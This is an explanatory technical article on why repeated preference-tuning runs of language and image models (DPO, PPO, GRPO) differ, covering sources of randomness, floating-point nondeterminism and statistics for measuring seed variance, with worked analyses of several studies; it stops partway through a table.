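# Run-to-run variance and training collapse in preference-tuned generative models

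## What is preference tuning, and what can differ between two runs of it?

Preference tuning is a stage of training for text and image generators that changes a model's weights so that outputs people prefer become more likely. In language models, it comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably give the answers people want. Preference tuning methods include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), direct preference optimization (DPO) and their many variants. Developers use them to make chatbots helpful and to make them refuse dangerous requests, so the reliability of preference tuning matters for safety as well as engineering.

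Preference tuning involves chance, as does nearly all training of neural networks. A developer chooses a recipe, which consists of the data, the method, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and the number of steps. One execution of the recipe is a run, and the model it has produced at a given step is a checkpoint. The software makes its random choices using a generator that starts from a single number, the training seed. The same recipe with a different training seed produces a different checkpoint. Often the difference doesn't matter, but some runs score worse, behave less safely or break down.

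### From comparisons to a tuned model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual RLHF pipeline. It opens with supervised fine-tuning, in which the pretrained model learns to imitate good example answers. The developer then samples two answers to each prompt from this fine-tuned model and asks people which they prefer. From these comparisons a further network, the reward model, learns to give any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, links scores to choices. If two answers to the same prompt have the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, then

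$$P(\text{people prefer the first answer})=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means people choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$.

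The last step optimises the generator itself, now called the policy and written $\pi$, against a frozen copy from before tuning, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves towards answers that are improbable under the reference model; $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this movement. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of answer it was trained on, and an unrestrained policy can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers, which is one form of collapse.

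DPO aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. For any reward function, the objective above has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can afford to compute $Z(x)$, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model:

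$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In words, the score of an answer is how much likelier the policy makes it than the reference model did, and training pushes these scores to rank each pair as people ranked it. Pairs in the wrong order get the larger push. The policy thus doubles as its own reward model, and the whole procedure becomes a classification task on stored pairs. (The version for diffusion image generators puts an approximation in place of the probabilities, which such models cannot readily compute.)

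In theory, a given reward function, reference model and $\beta$ determine one optimal policy, so the seed should not matter. A real run has finite data and a fixed number of steps, so it stops short of that optimum, at a policy that depends on the path training took.

### PPO and GRPO

The early RLHF systems optimised the objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes answers, called rollouts, to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and the software subtracts the KL penalty token by token. Another network, the value model or critic, predicts the reward still to come at each point in the answer. A token's advantage measures how far the outcome exceeded that prediction, and training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. PPO maximises the average of $\min(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A)$,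 where $\rho$ is a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the rollout, and $A$ is its advantage. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage adds nothing more to this average once its probability has risen by a fifth. According to *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), updates would become excessively large without such a limit.

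Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes the critic, which is typically about as large as the policy and hard to train when only the last token of an answer receives a score. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. For each question, they sampled a group of 64 answers, scored them, and computed each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an answer gets this advantage. GRPO keeps the clipping and moves the KL term from the reward into the loss.

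Dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify small differences in reward. Four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 have advantages of about 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Four answers that a reward model scores 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.00 have almost exactly the same advantages, although a gap of 0.01 may be just noise in the reward model. If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of these losses, notes that the variability of the estimate depends on the size of the group and the diversity of its rewards.

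### Where chance enters

The earliest source of difference between two runs is the random seed used in pretraining, before preference tuning begins. Differences between base models pretrained with different seeds carry over into all later training. Experimenters can remove this source of variation by starting every run from the same base model, but they then can't measure its effect.

Runs can also differ in the initial values of any weights that tuning adds. A reward model is usually the fine-tuned language model plus one new linear layer, the reward head, which starts from random values. Many recipes freeze the policy's original weights and train adapters, small added matrices that also start partly at random. DPO that trains all of a model's own weights adds no new ones. At step zero the policy equals the reference model, so the implied score of every answer is zero and every run starts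 from the same loss, $\log 2$ per pair.

Such runs can still differ in data order. Each update depends on the weights produced by earlier updates, so the same batches in a different order lead to different final weights. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares models trained with one recipe, and the seed of the later training stage controls only the data order.

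PPO and GRPO add randomness at every step, because the policy samples its rollouts. DPO does too when it trains on answers sampled during training. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on rollouts sampled at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. For mathematics problems, their DPO runs also paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one.

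Preference labels are also random. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, when two answers' scores differ by 1, people pick the lower-scoring one 27% of the time, so a second round of labelling would give a different dataset. A rerun on stored labels doesn't add this variation, but a rerun may well add it if a person or a model judges new answers during training.

Many papers call a method "robust" if it still works when some of the preferences are mislabeled. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) classifies such noise as a data quality issue. Run-to-run variance concerns robustness to reruns, and neither kind of robustness implies the other. A method could tolerate a fifth of the labels being wrong and still produce noticeably different models from different seeds, while a perfectly repeatable program will learn the same errors from bad labels every time.

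System nondeterminism remains even when every seed is the same. Computers store fractions to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a more everyday example, which adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in work with language models, the numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the sum rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds back to 1 as well. In the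 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same total.

Graphics processors (GPUs) split a long sum over many cores, and the order of the additions can differ between two identical jobs. In text generation, the order changes with the batch size, since the software divides up the sums differently for large and small batches. Thinking Machines reject the usual explanation, that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, for text generation because the usual operations there do not depend on which core finishes first. A test that repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave results identical to the last bit. In training, the timing of the cores can also change the order, because training has to compute gradients and the common FlashAttention routine does so with additions that happen in whatever order the cores finish.

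The batch-size effect can also affect online training, which generates text as it goes. Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on finished models under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always taking the most probable token to avoid random sampling. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in BF16, the standard deviation of accuracy was 9 percentage points on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, or about three of its 30 problems, and 1 point on a set of 500 problems. In FP32, it was zero on the contest and about a tenth of a point on the larger set.

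### How a small difference grows

An error in the last digit can grow during training. Each step computes its update from the current weights, so two copies with slightly different weights receive slightly different updates. In plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, a small difference $\delta$ between the copies becomes roughly $(I-\eta H)\,\delta$ after one step, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. This multiplication enlarges $\delta$ in directions where the loss curves downward, or curves upward too sharply for the learning rate. Repeated over thousands of steps, it would make the difference grow exponentially.

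Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how far this happens. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, changed one copy slightly, and trained both further on the same data in the same order, with deterministic arithmetic. Copies without the change stayed identical, so any divergence came from the change alone. For a small image classifier, changing a single weight at the start was enough to lead the copies to separate solutions. The evidence was a loss barrier, meaning that networks made by blending the two copies' weights did worse than either copy. The same change made 0.5% of the way into training had much less effect. The difference did not grow exponentially, so the linear formula shows how a difference can grow but gets the rate wrong. Test accuracy stayed between 88% and 90% across all the training settings, so two runs can end with quite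 different weights and be about equally good at the task.

Preference tuning starts from a pretrained network, and pretrained networks proved orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones. But in some language tasks, more pretraining made fine-tuning less stable, both for the small text model BERT and for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo, and none of these experiments used preference data. Training from random weights can greatly magnify hardware noise. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports that two pretraining runs of a 150-million-parameter model with the same seed ended up 1.12 apart on its distance measure, compared with 1.41 for runs with different pretraining seeds. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes earlier work on image networks in which higher numerical precision reduced the spread between identical training runs but did not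 remove it.

In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, both copies learned from the same data. The same holds for offline DPO, whose preference pairs exist before training starts. In an online method, the policy generates its own training data, so differences between runs can also grow through the data. Suppose rounding changes one token in an early GRPO rollout. The rest of that answer comes out differently and earns a different reward, which shifts the group's mean and standard deviation and therefore the advantages of all the other answers in the group. The resulting update changes what the policy generates at the next step, so two runs with the same seed and prompts soon learn from different text.

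A method can be more or less online, depending on how often the copy of the model that writes the answers receives the latest weights. Lanchantin and colleagues updated this copy after every training step (online), every 5, 10 or 100 steps, or never (offline). On AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to judge responses to open-ended instructions, DPO reached a win rate of 53% offline, 83% online and 82% with an update every ten steps. Developers therefore have a strong reason to train online, or nearly so, whatever the effect on repeatability. The reported results don't measure that effect. The standard errors in the mathematics results, over "50 random seeds", come from sampling 50 answers per problem from a finished model, not from repeating the training, so a second training run could land well outside the error bars.

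## How is variation between training runs measured?

The way to find out how much a recipe's results vary is to train with it more than once. In the basic design, an experimenter runs the recipe $R$ times with different training seeds, then tests each of the $R$ models $m$ times. Each test is one pass over a whole benchmark with a new sampling seed. The score of model $i$ on pass $j$ is

$$s_{ij}=\mu+a_i+e_{ij}$$

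where $\mu$ is the score the recipe would average over endlessly many runs, $a_i$ is how far model $i$ really lies from that average, and $e_{ij}$ is the luck of one pass. If the $a_i$ have variance $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$, the $e_{ij}$ have variance $\sigma^2_{\text{samp}}$ and all of them are independent, then the standard error (SE) of the overall average follows from

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{samp}}}{R\,m}$$

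All $m$ passes on a model share the same $a_i$, so extra passes do nothing to average it out. Only training more models does.

Suppose models from one recipe differ with a standard deviation (SD) of 2 points, a single pass adds noise with an SD of 6 points, and the experimenter can run 192 passes in total.

| Models trained | Passes per model | Run part of SE² | Sampling part of SE² | SE (points) |
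|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 4.00 | 0.19 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 64 | 1.33 | 0.19 | 1.23 |
| 12 | 16 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.72 |

With one model, the standard error would still be 2 points even after a million passes. The experimenter couldn't detect this from the model's scores, because they show only the spread between passes, which gives a standard error of 0.43 points, almost five times too small.

The averages of the $R$ models differ partly because of sampling noise, so their variance estimates $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}+\sigma^2_{\text{samp}}/m$. To estimate the run variance, the experimenter measures the sampling noise by testing one model repeatedly, then subtracts it. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), fixed checkpoints tested under three sampling seeds with 32 answers per problem had SDs of 0.2 to 0.8 points on 83 problems from the AMC mathematics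 contest and 0.7 to 1.2 points on 30 AIME problems. Three training runs of the paper's own method had an SD of 0.3 points, and sampling noise could account for most of that.

Another approach is to remove the sampling noise by always taking the most probable token (temperature 0). *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares five models that differ only in the seed of their fine-tuning, which used no preference data. At temperature 0, the spread in harmfulness comes from training, apart from the rounding effects that Yuan and colleagues measured. At temperature 0.7, it comes from both training and sampling. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned for four epochs could end up with a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82. Testing at temperature 0 takes little compute, but it measures something slightly different from what users get,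 because a model that refuses at temperature 0 may still comply one time in ten when it samples.

Scores also vary from one checkpoint to the next within a run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) therefore measures seed noise by averaging each run's score over its last few checkpoints, then taking the SD across runs. Because repeating the training of a large model is so expensive, the paper proposes using the variation among one run's final checkpoints as a substitute. But those checkpoints share nearly all of their training history, so comparing them can't show whether another seed would have led to a different result. Averaging the scores first also understates the variation a developer faces, because a developer releases a single checkpoint.

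The formula also treats the benchmark's questions as fixed. Different questions would produce different scores, and adding training runs doesn't reduce this uncertainty because every model answers the same questions. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) calls the choice of questions the dominant source of uncertainty in benchmark scores. It reports SDs below half a point on all five tasks measured when an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model was tested three times at temperature 0, and warns against using those SDs to decide whether two models differ. The problem is smaller when comparing two runs on one fixed benchmark, though a gap between them may still be specific to those questions.

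### Sampling noise on small benchmarks

On a small benchmark, sampling noise can be large enough to hide any other difference in scores. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine mathematics models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters under 20 sampling seeds each, without retraining them. Two of their benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, have 30 and 40 problems, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 or 2.5 percentage points.

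Hochlehnert and colleagues put the standard deviation across seeds at 5 to 15 points. The upper end looks too high. If a model answers each problem independently, the standard deviation of its score on 30 problems can't exceed 9.1 points, and it reaches that maximum only if the model has a 50% chance of solving every problem. Fifteen points is more plausible as the gap between the best and worst pass. Either way, a single pass over a 30-problem benchmark is close to useless for comparing models of similar strength. Averaging ten passes, the minimum they recommend, cuts the noise by a factor of about three. When they retested several 1.5-billion-parameter models under uniform conditions, the gains that recent reinforcement learning methods had shown fell within the seed-to-seed spread of the underlying DeepSeek model.

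Averaging over fewer answers can leave a lot of noise in the scores. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports scores for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, averaged over eight answers per problem. On the HMMT 2025 contest, the same checkpoint scored 21.7, 20.4 and 27.1 under three evaluation seeds.

### Sampling seeds mistaken for training seeds

Many papers don't make clear whether their seeds vary training or only sampling, and a claim that results are "robust across seeds" often covers only sampling seeds. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, compare their method, RePO, with DPO and four other preference-tuning methods on Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Their main results come from one evaluation per model at temperature 0. An appendix on "multi-seed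 evaluation" adds means, standard deviations and 95% confidence intervals for the mathematics benchmarks over seeds 41 to 45. These seeds control only how the finished models sample their answers at temperature 0.7, and no models were retrained for the check.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 79.3 after RePO and 76.1 after DPO, each with an SD of 0.9. This is good evidence that one RePO checkpoint beats one DPO checkpoint, but $R$ in the formula is still 1. Kim and colleagues claim only that the comparisons are robust to "sampling-induced variability", which is accurate. But a reader who sees "± 0.9" next to a method's name will easily mistake it for a property of the method.

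Image generation has the same problem. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned two image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, with a range of rewards, and a judge model compared the generators' images on 1,000 prompts. To check "cross-seed stability", they generated all the images twice more from the same trained models. The standard deviation of a model's average win rate over the three rounds was at most 0.91 points for the Stable Diffusion models and 1.17 for the FLUX models. The 1.17 is for the original FLUX model, which had no preference tuning in this experiment, so differences between tuning runs can't have contributed to it. The low figures show that 1,000 prompts are enough to average out random variation between individual images, but they don't show whether a second GRPO run would produce an equally good model.

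"Run" and "seed" can also refer to testing rather than training. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) uses "5 independent runs" to mean five passes over a test by a finished model, and warns that two sets of five passes can differ when the test has only 30 questions. In *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of logical reasoning, a seed selects the test questions. Scores for eight models over 20 such draws gave an intraclass correlation of 0.95, meaning that about 95% of the variance came from differences between the models and test conditions, and very little from differences between draws. That number depends on which models are compared. Mixing very weak and very strong models will push it towards 1 however noisy the test is.

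Some studies repeat only part of the training. One experiment in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) varies the seed of the last training stage and starts every run from the same checkpoint from the earlier stages. The paper states that the resulting standard deviation does not cover variation in the full pipeline. For any claim about seeds, it is useful to check how many models were trained and from what starting point.

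### A worked case: ActiveUltraFeedback

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) present a system that chooses which pairs of answers to label for preference tuning. To learn which differences between datasets they could trust, they measured how much their training and evaluation vary. They trained with five different seeds and also, as a control that most papers lack, five times with the same seed, 42. The spread between the same-seed runs comes from system nondeterminism and any noise in the evaluation, so an effect of the seed has to show up as extra spread between the runs with different seeds.

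All runs start from Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that has had supervised fine-tuning but no preference tuning, and train it with LoRA, a common kind of adapter. For the seed comparison, Melikidze and colleagues explicitly shuffled the dataset according to the seed. Without this step, the seed might not reach the data sampler, and the data order would then stay the same across runs. They tested the DPO models on GSM8K, IFEval (following instructions), TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) and AlpacaEval 2. They tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a model gives better answers higher scores. All results are gains over the base model on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.01 is one percentage point.

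DPO raised the average of the four benchmarks by 0.035, both across seeds and at the fixed seed (42). The SD was 0.003 across seeds and 0.004 at the fixed seed. The SDs on individual benchmarks were also similar, at 0.005 across seeds and 0.003 at the fixed seed on GSM8K, 0.006 and 0.011 on IFEval, 0.001 and 0.000 on TruthfulQA, and 0.006 and 0.008 on AlpacaEval 2. Subtracting the fixed-seed variance from the variance across seeds gives a negative number for the average, so five runs showed no detectable effect of the seed.

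There are at least two possible explanations for the similar SDs. Rounding differences may grow during training until two runs with the same seed differ as much as two runs with different seeds. Or both SDs may consist largely of evaluation noise, which would affect the two sets of runs equally. Melikidze and colleagues suspect such noise on AlpacaEval 2, where the models have to generate their answers. Testing one DPO checkpoint several times would distinguish between these explanations, but the stability figures include no such test.

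The reward models, by contrast, varied more across seeds than at the fixed seed. The SD of their average score was 0.011 across seeds and 0.004 at the fixed seed, and all six sub-scores showed the same pattern. The largest contrast was on "Ties", which tests how a reward model treats answers of similar quality, with an SD of 0.072 across seeds and 0.008 at the fixed seed. Evaluation noise is unlikely to explain these figures because a reward model generates no text. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the variation on Ties to algorithmic randomness, such as initial weights and data order, and the control supports this explanation.

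They also trained SimPO and IPO, two relatives of DPO, with five seeds each. SimPO adjusts an answer's score for its length, and IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. The SDs of the average were 0.015 for SimPO and 0.011 for IPO, well above DPO's 0.003. Nearly all of this comes from AlpacaEval 2, where both methods had an SD of 0.036. But both also gained far more on that benchmark (0.273 and 0.304, compared with DPO's 0.028), so their spread was smaller as a share of the gain (about 13% and 12%, against DPO's 21%). Whether SimPO and IPO are less stable than DPO therefore depends on whether spread is measured in absolute points or relative to the gain.

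A further test repeated both the selection of answer pairs and the training, while keeping the candidate answers and their quality scores fixed. Over five seeds, the SD of the average benchmark score was 0.006 for each of two selection methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB. DeltaUCB's average gains over these seeds were 0.101 on the four benchmarks and 0.282 on RewardBench 2. Its gains in the paper's main comparison were 0.120 and 0.339, about three and five SDs higher. Seed variation is unlikely to explain such large gaps, so some other setting probably differed between the two experiments.

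### How far to trust a standard deviation from five runs

An SD from five runs is itself a rough estimate. If scores follow a normal distribution and $R$ runs have a sample SD of $s$, the 95% confidence interval for the true value is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{R-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}}\;\le\;\sigma\;\le\;s\sqrt{\frac{R-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

where the two $\chi^2$ values are percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with $R-1$ degrees of freedom. For five runs they are 11.14 and 0.48, so the interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Three runs, the most common number in these papers, give 0.5 to 6.3 times. Ten give 0.7 to 1.8, and even 20 leave a range of 0.8 to 1.5. Applied to the SDs from Melikidze and colleagues, who give no intervals for them, the formula produces the following.

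| Score | SD, five seeds | 95% interval | SD, five reruns of seed 42 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, average | 0.003 | 0.002–0.009 | 0.004 | 0.002–0.011 |
| Reward model, average | 0.011 | 0.007–0.032 | 0.004 | 0.002–0.011 |
| Reward model, Ties | 0.072 | 0.043–0.207 | 0.008 | 0.005–0.023 |
| SimPO, average | 0.015 | 0.009–0.043 | – | – |
| IPO, average | 0.011 | 0.007–0.032 | – | – |

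The contrast on Ties is clear because its two intervals are far apart, but the intervals for the reward model's average overlap. Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is real, so the standard test uses the ratio of the two SDs. With five runs in each group, that ratio must exceed about 3.1 to be significant at the 5% level. The ratio for the reward model's average is 2.75, just below the threshold, while the ratios for all six of its sub-scores are above it, ranging from 3.8 to 9. The sub-scores come from the same ten models, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence, but together they are strong evidence that the seed matters for these reward models.

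SimPO's spread is five times DPO's, which passes the test. IPO's is 3.7 times DPO's and passes narrowly, but the paper rounds DPO's standard deviation to 0.003, so IPO's true ratio could be as low as 3.0, which would fail. This evidence is not enough to rank SimPO and IPO against each other. The DPO comparison between seeds and fixed-seed reruns shows no difference, but it could easily have missed one, because the test needs a ratio of 3.1 and would usually miss a seed effect that doubled the spread.

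Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference of 0.008 on the four benchmarks, or 0.02 on RewardBench 2, as significant. When two single runs each have an SD of $s$, chance alone produces a gap larger than $2.8s$ about 5% of the time. For DPO training, with an SD of 0.003, that gap is about 0.008, so the first threshold is right if the SD is right and only the DPO training varies. For the whole procedure, including the choice of pairs, the SD is 0.006 and the threshold should be about 0.017. The reward model's SD is 0.011, so the threshold on RewardBench 2 should be about 0.03, and 0.02 is too lenient.

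All of this assumes normally distributed scores. If one run in 20 collapses, five runs will usually include no collapse, so neither the SD nor its interval will reflect that risk.

### What each summary hides

The standard deviation (SD) is the usual summary. It works well when runs scatter evenly around their average, but it doesn't show the shape of the scatter. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* reports four training runs of one fine-tuning recipe, which answered 69.9%, 66.5%, 67.0% and 66.5% of trivia questions correctly. The SD is 1.6 points, but three of the runs are within half a point of each other and the fourth is about 3 points higher. The problem is worse when a run collapses. Scores of 60, 60, 60, 60 and 10 have a mean of 50 and an SD of 22, though no run scored near 50. In such cases, it is more informative to report the number of collapsed runs alongside the SD of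 the rest.

An SD also depends on which score it describes. In the ActiveUltraFeedback analysis, the reward models' average score had an SD of 0.011. If the six sub-scores had varied independently, that SD would have been about 0.016, so some sub-scores probably fell in the runs where others rose, which the average conceals. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that, among models fine-tuned with three seeds on the same instructions, without preference data, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied a little less than measures of cognitive bias. Some of the bias measures were near zero for one seed and much higher for another. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model differed in accuracy by more than any change of data or recipe had achieved, but all three kept their written reasoning entirely in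 Greek, as intended.

The range, the highest score minus the lowest, is easy to understand and reflects the extremes, but it tends to grow with the number of runs. With normally distributed scores, it averages 1.7 SDs for three runs, 2.3 for five and 3.1 for ten, so a paper's results will look less stable simply because it has more runs. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), on how language models learn grammar, uses the range over three seeds in 3,264 test conditions, after rescaling accuracy to run from 0 to 1. The average range was 0.061 and the median only 0.020. Most conditions were stable, but a minority with large differences between seeds raised the average.

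For safety, the worst run may matter more than the typical one, since a developer who trains once could end up with it. Like the range, the worst score depends on the number of runs. The lowest of five normally distributed scores is on average 1.2 SDs below the mean, and the lowest of 20 is 1.9 below. An acceptable worst score from only three runs is therefore weak evidence that other runs would be acceptable. Bad luck in evaluation also tends to contribute to the lowest score, so the worst run needs a second test with fresh sampling seeds before anyone draws conclusions from it.

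None of these summaries show whether two models with the same score succeed and fail on the same prompts. If two runs each produce a model that refuses 90 out of 100 harmful requests, the models may comply with the same 10 requests or with two entirely different sets of 10. The SD of the refusal rate is zero in both cases, but agreement per prompt, the share of prompts on which the two models do the same thing, is 100% in the first case and 80% in the second. Agreement has to be compared with the level expected by chance, because two models that each refuse 90% of requests at random, independently of each other, would still agree on 82% of them. When the models sample their answers, the same model will also refuse some prompts on one pass and comply with them on another, and only disagreement between models beyond that level can come from training. Agreement also doesn't show whether one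 model is safer, since two models can agree on 80% of prompts whether they are equally safe or one complies with 20 more requests than the other. Measuring how strongly refusals on individual prompts correlate between runs therefore requires each model's answer to every prompt, which a table of average scores does not contain.

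## How much do scores differ when the same recipe is run again?

Studies that retrained a model with new seeds report standard deviations from a few tenths of a point to more than four points. The table below lists results from three of these studies, which cover three kinds of training.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on stored preference pairs. They compared SimPO with their own method, GAPO, which gives less weight to pairs whose ranking would flip after a small change to the model's parameters. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SD-Search*, used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Their reward is verifiable because it measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. They also retrained AutoRefine, an earlier method of the same kind, and Thinker,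 which fine-tunes a model on search traces built with the help of a 72-billion-parameter model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes supervised fine-tuning of a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model to reason in Greek. The model uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for each token.

| Training stage | Model and method | Runs | What varied | Benchmark | Mean | SD (points) | 95% interval for the SD |
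|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference tuning | Mistral 7B, GAPO | 3 | Training seed | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 38.2 | 0.48 | 0.2–3.0 |
| Preference tuning | Mistral 7B, SimPO | 3 | Training seed | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 33.8 | 1.40 | 0.7–8.8 |
| Preference tuning | Mistral 7B, GAPO | 3 | Training seed | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 34.5 | 0.72 | 0.4–4.5 |
| Preference tuning | Mistral 7B, SimPO | 3 | Training seed | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 31.4 | 1.37 | 0.7–8.6 |
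| Verifiable reward | Qwen2.5 3B, SD-Search | 5 | Training seed | Average of seven question sets | 42.8 | 0.8 | 0.5–2.3 |
| Verifiable reward | Qwen2.5 3B, AutoRefine | 5 | Training seed | Average of seven question sets | 40.4 | 0.8 | 0.5–2.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Qwen2.5 3B, Thinker | 5 | Training seed | Average of seven question sets | 42.9 | 0.7 | 0.4–2.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Qwen3.6 35B, LoRA | 3 | Initial adapter weights and data order | 1,000 Greek questions | 73.8 | 4.4 | 2.3–27.7 |

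The intervals, calculated with the chi-squared formula for a sample SD, are too wide to support most comparisons between rows. GAPO looks steadier than SimPO, with an SD about a third as large on the plain win rate, but the difference is not significant at the 5% level. With three runs in each group, the larger SD would have to be more than 6.2 times the smaller, and here it is 2.9 times.

Thinker's slightly smaller spread (0.7 versus 0.8) can't support the claim that supervised fine-tuning is more repeatable than reinforcement learning, though Ma and colleagues describe it as consistent with that claim. The largest spread in the table comes from supervised fine-tuning. In their account of training costs, Ma and colleagues also describe Thinker's fine-tuning as a stage before reinforcement learning, so the comparison may not be between the two kinds of training.

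The Mistral experiment also shows that a published score can overstate how well a method usually performs. Cho and colleagues developed GAPO using seed 42, and their main results come from that seed. GAPO's length-adjusted win rate was 35.7 with seed 42, but 33.9, 34.3 and 35.3 with three fresh seeds. SimPO dropped less, from 32.1 to an average of 31.4. Anyone who tunes settings on one seed will partly choose settings that happen to suit that seed. GAPO still beat SimPO on every seed, but its lead averaged 3.1 points on the fresh seeds, compared with 3.6 on seed 42.

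### Benchmark size

Some of the variation between studies comes from the size of their tests, and it is possible to work out how much. Suppose every run has the same overall ability, and each question $i$ comes out right with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. The variance of the score on $n$ questions is then

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\;\le\;\frac{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{n}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average score. The square root of the right-hand side is a ceiling on the spread that luck with individual questions can produce. If the measured SD is well above the ceiling, many questions must have moved together, which means that some runs really were better than others. An SD below the ceiling needs no difference in overall ability.

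Applied to SD-Search's five runs, the formula gives the following.

| Question set | Questions | Measured SD (points) | Ceiling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 14,267 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2Wiki | 12,576 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| HotpotQA | 7,405 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| NQ | 3,610 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| MuSiQue | 2,417 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
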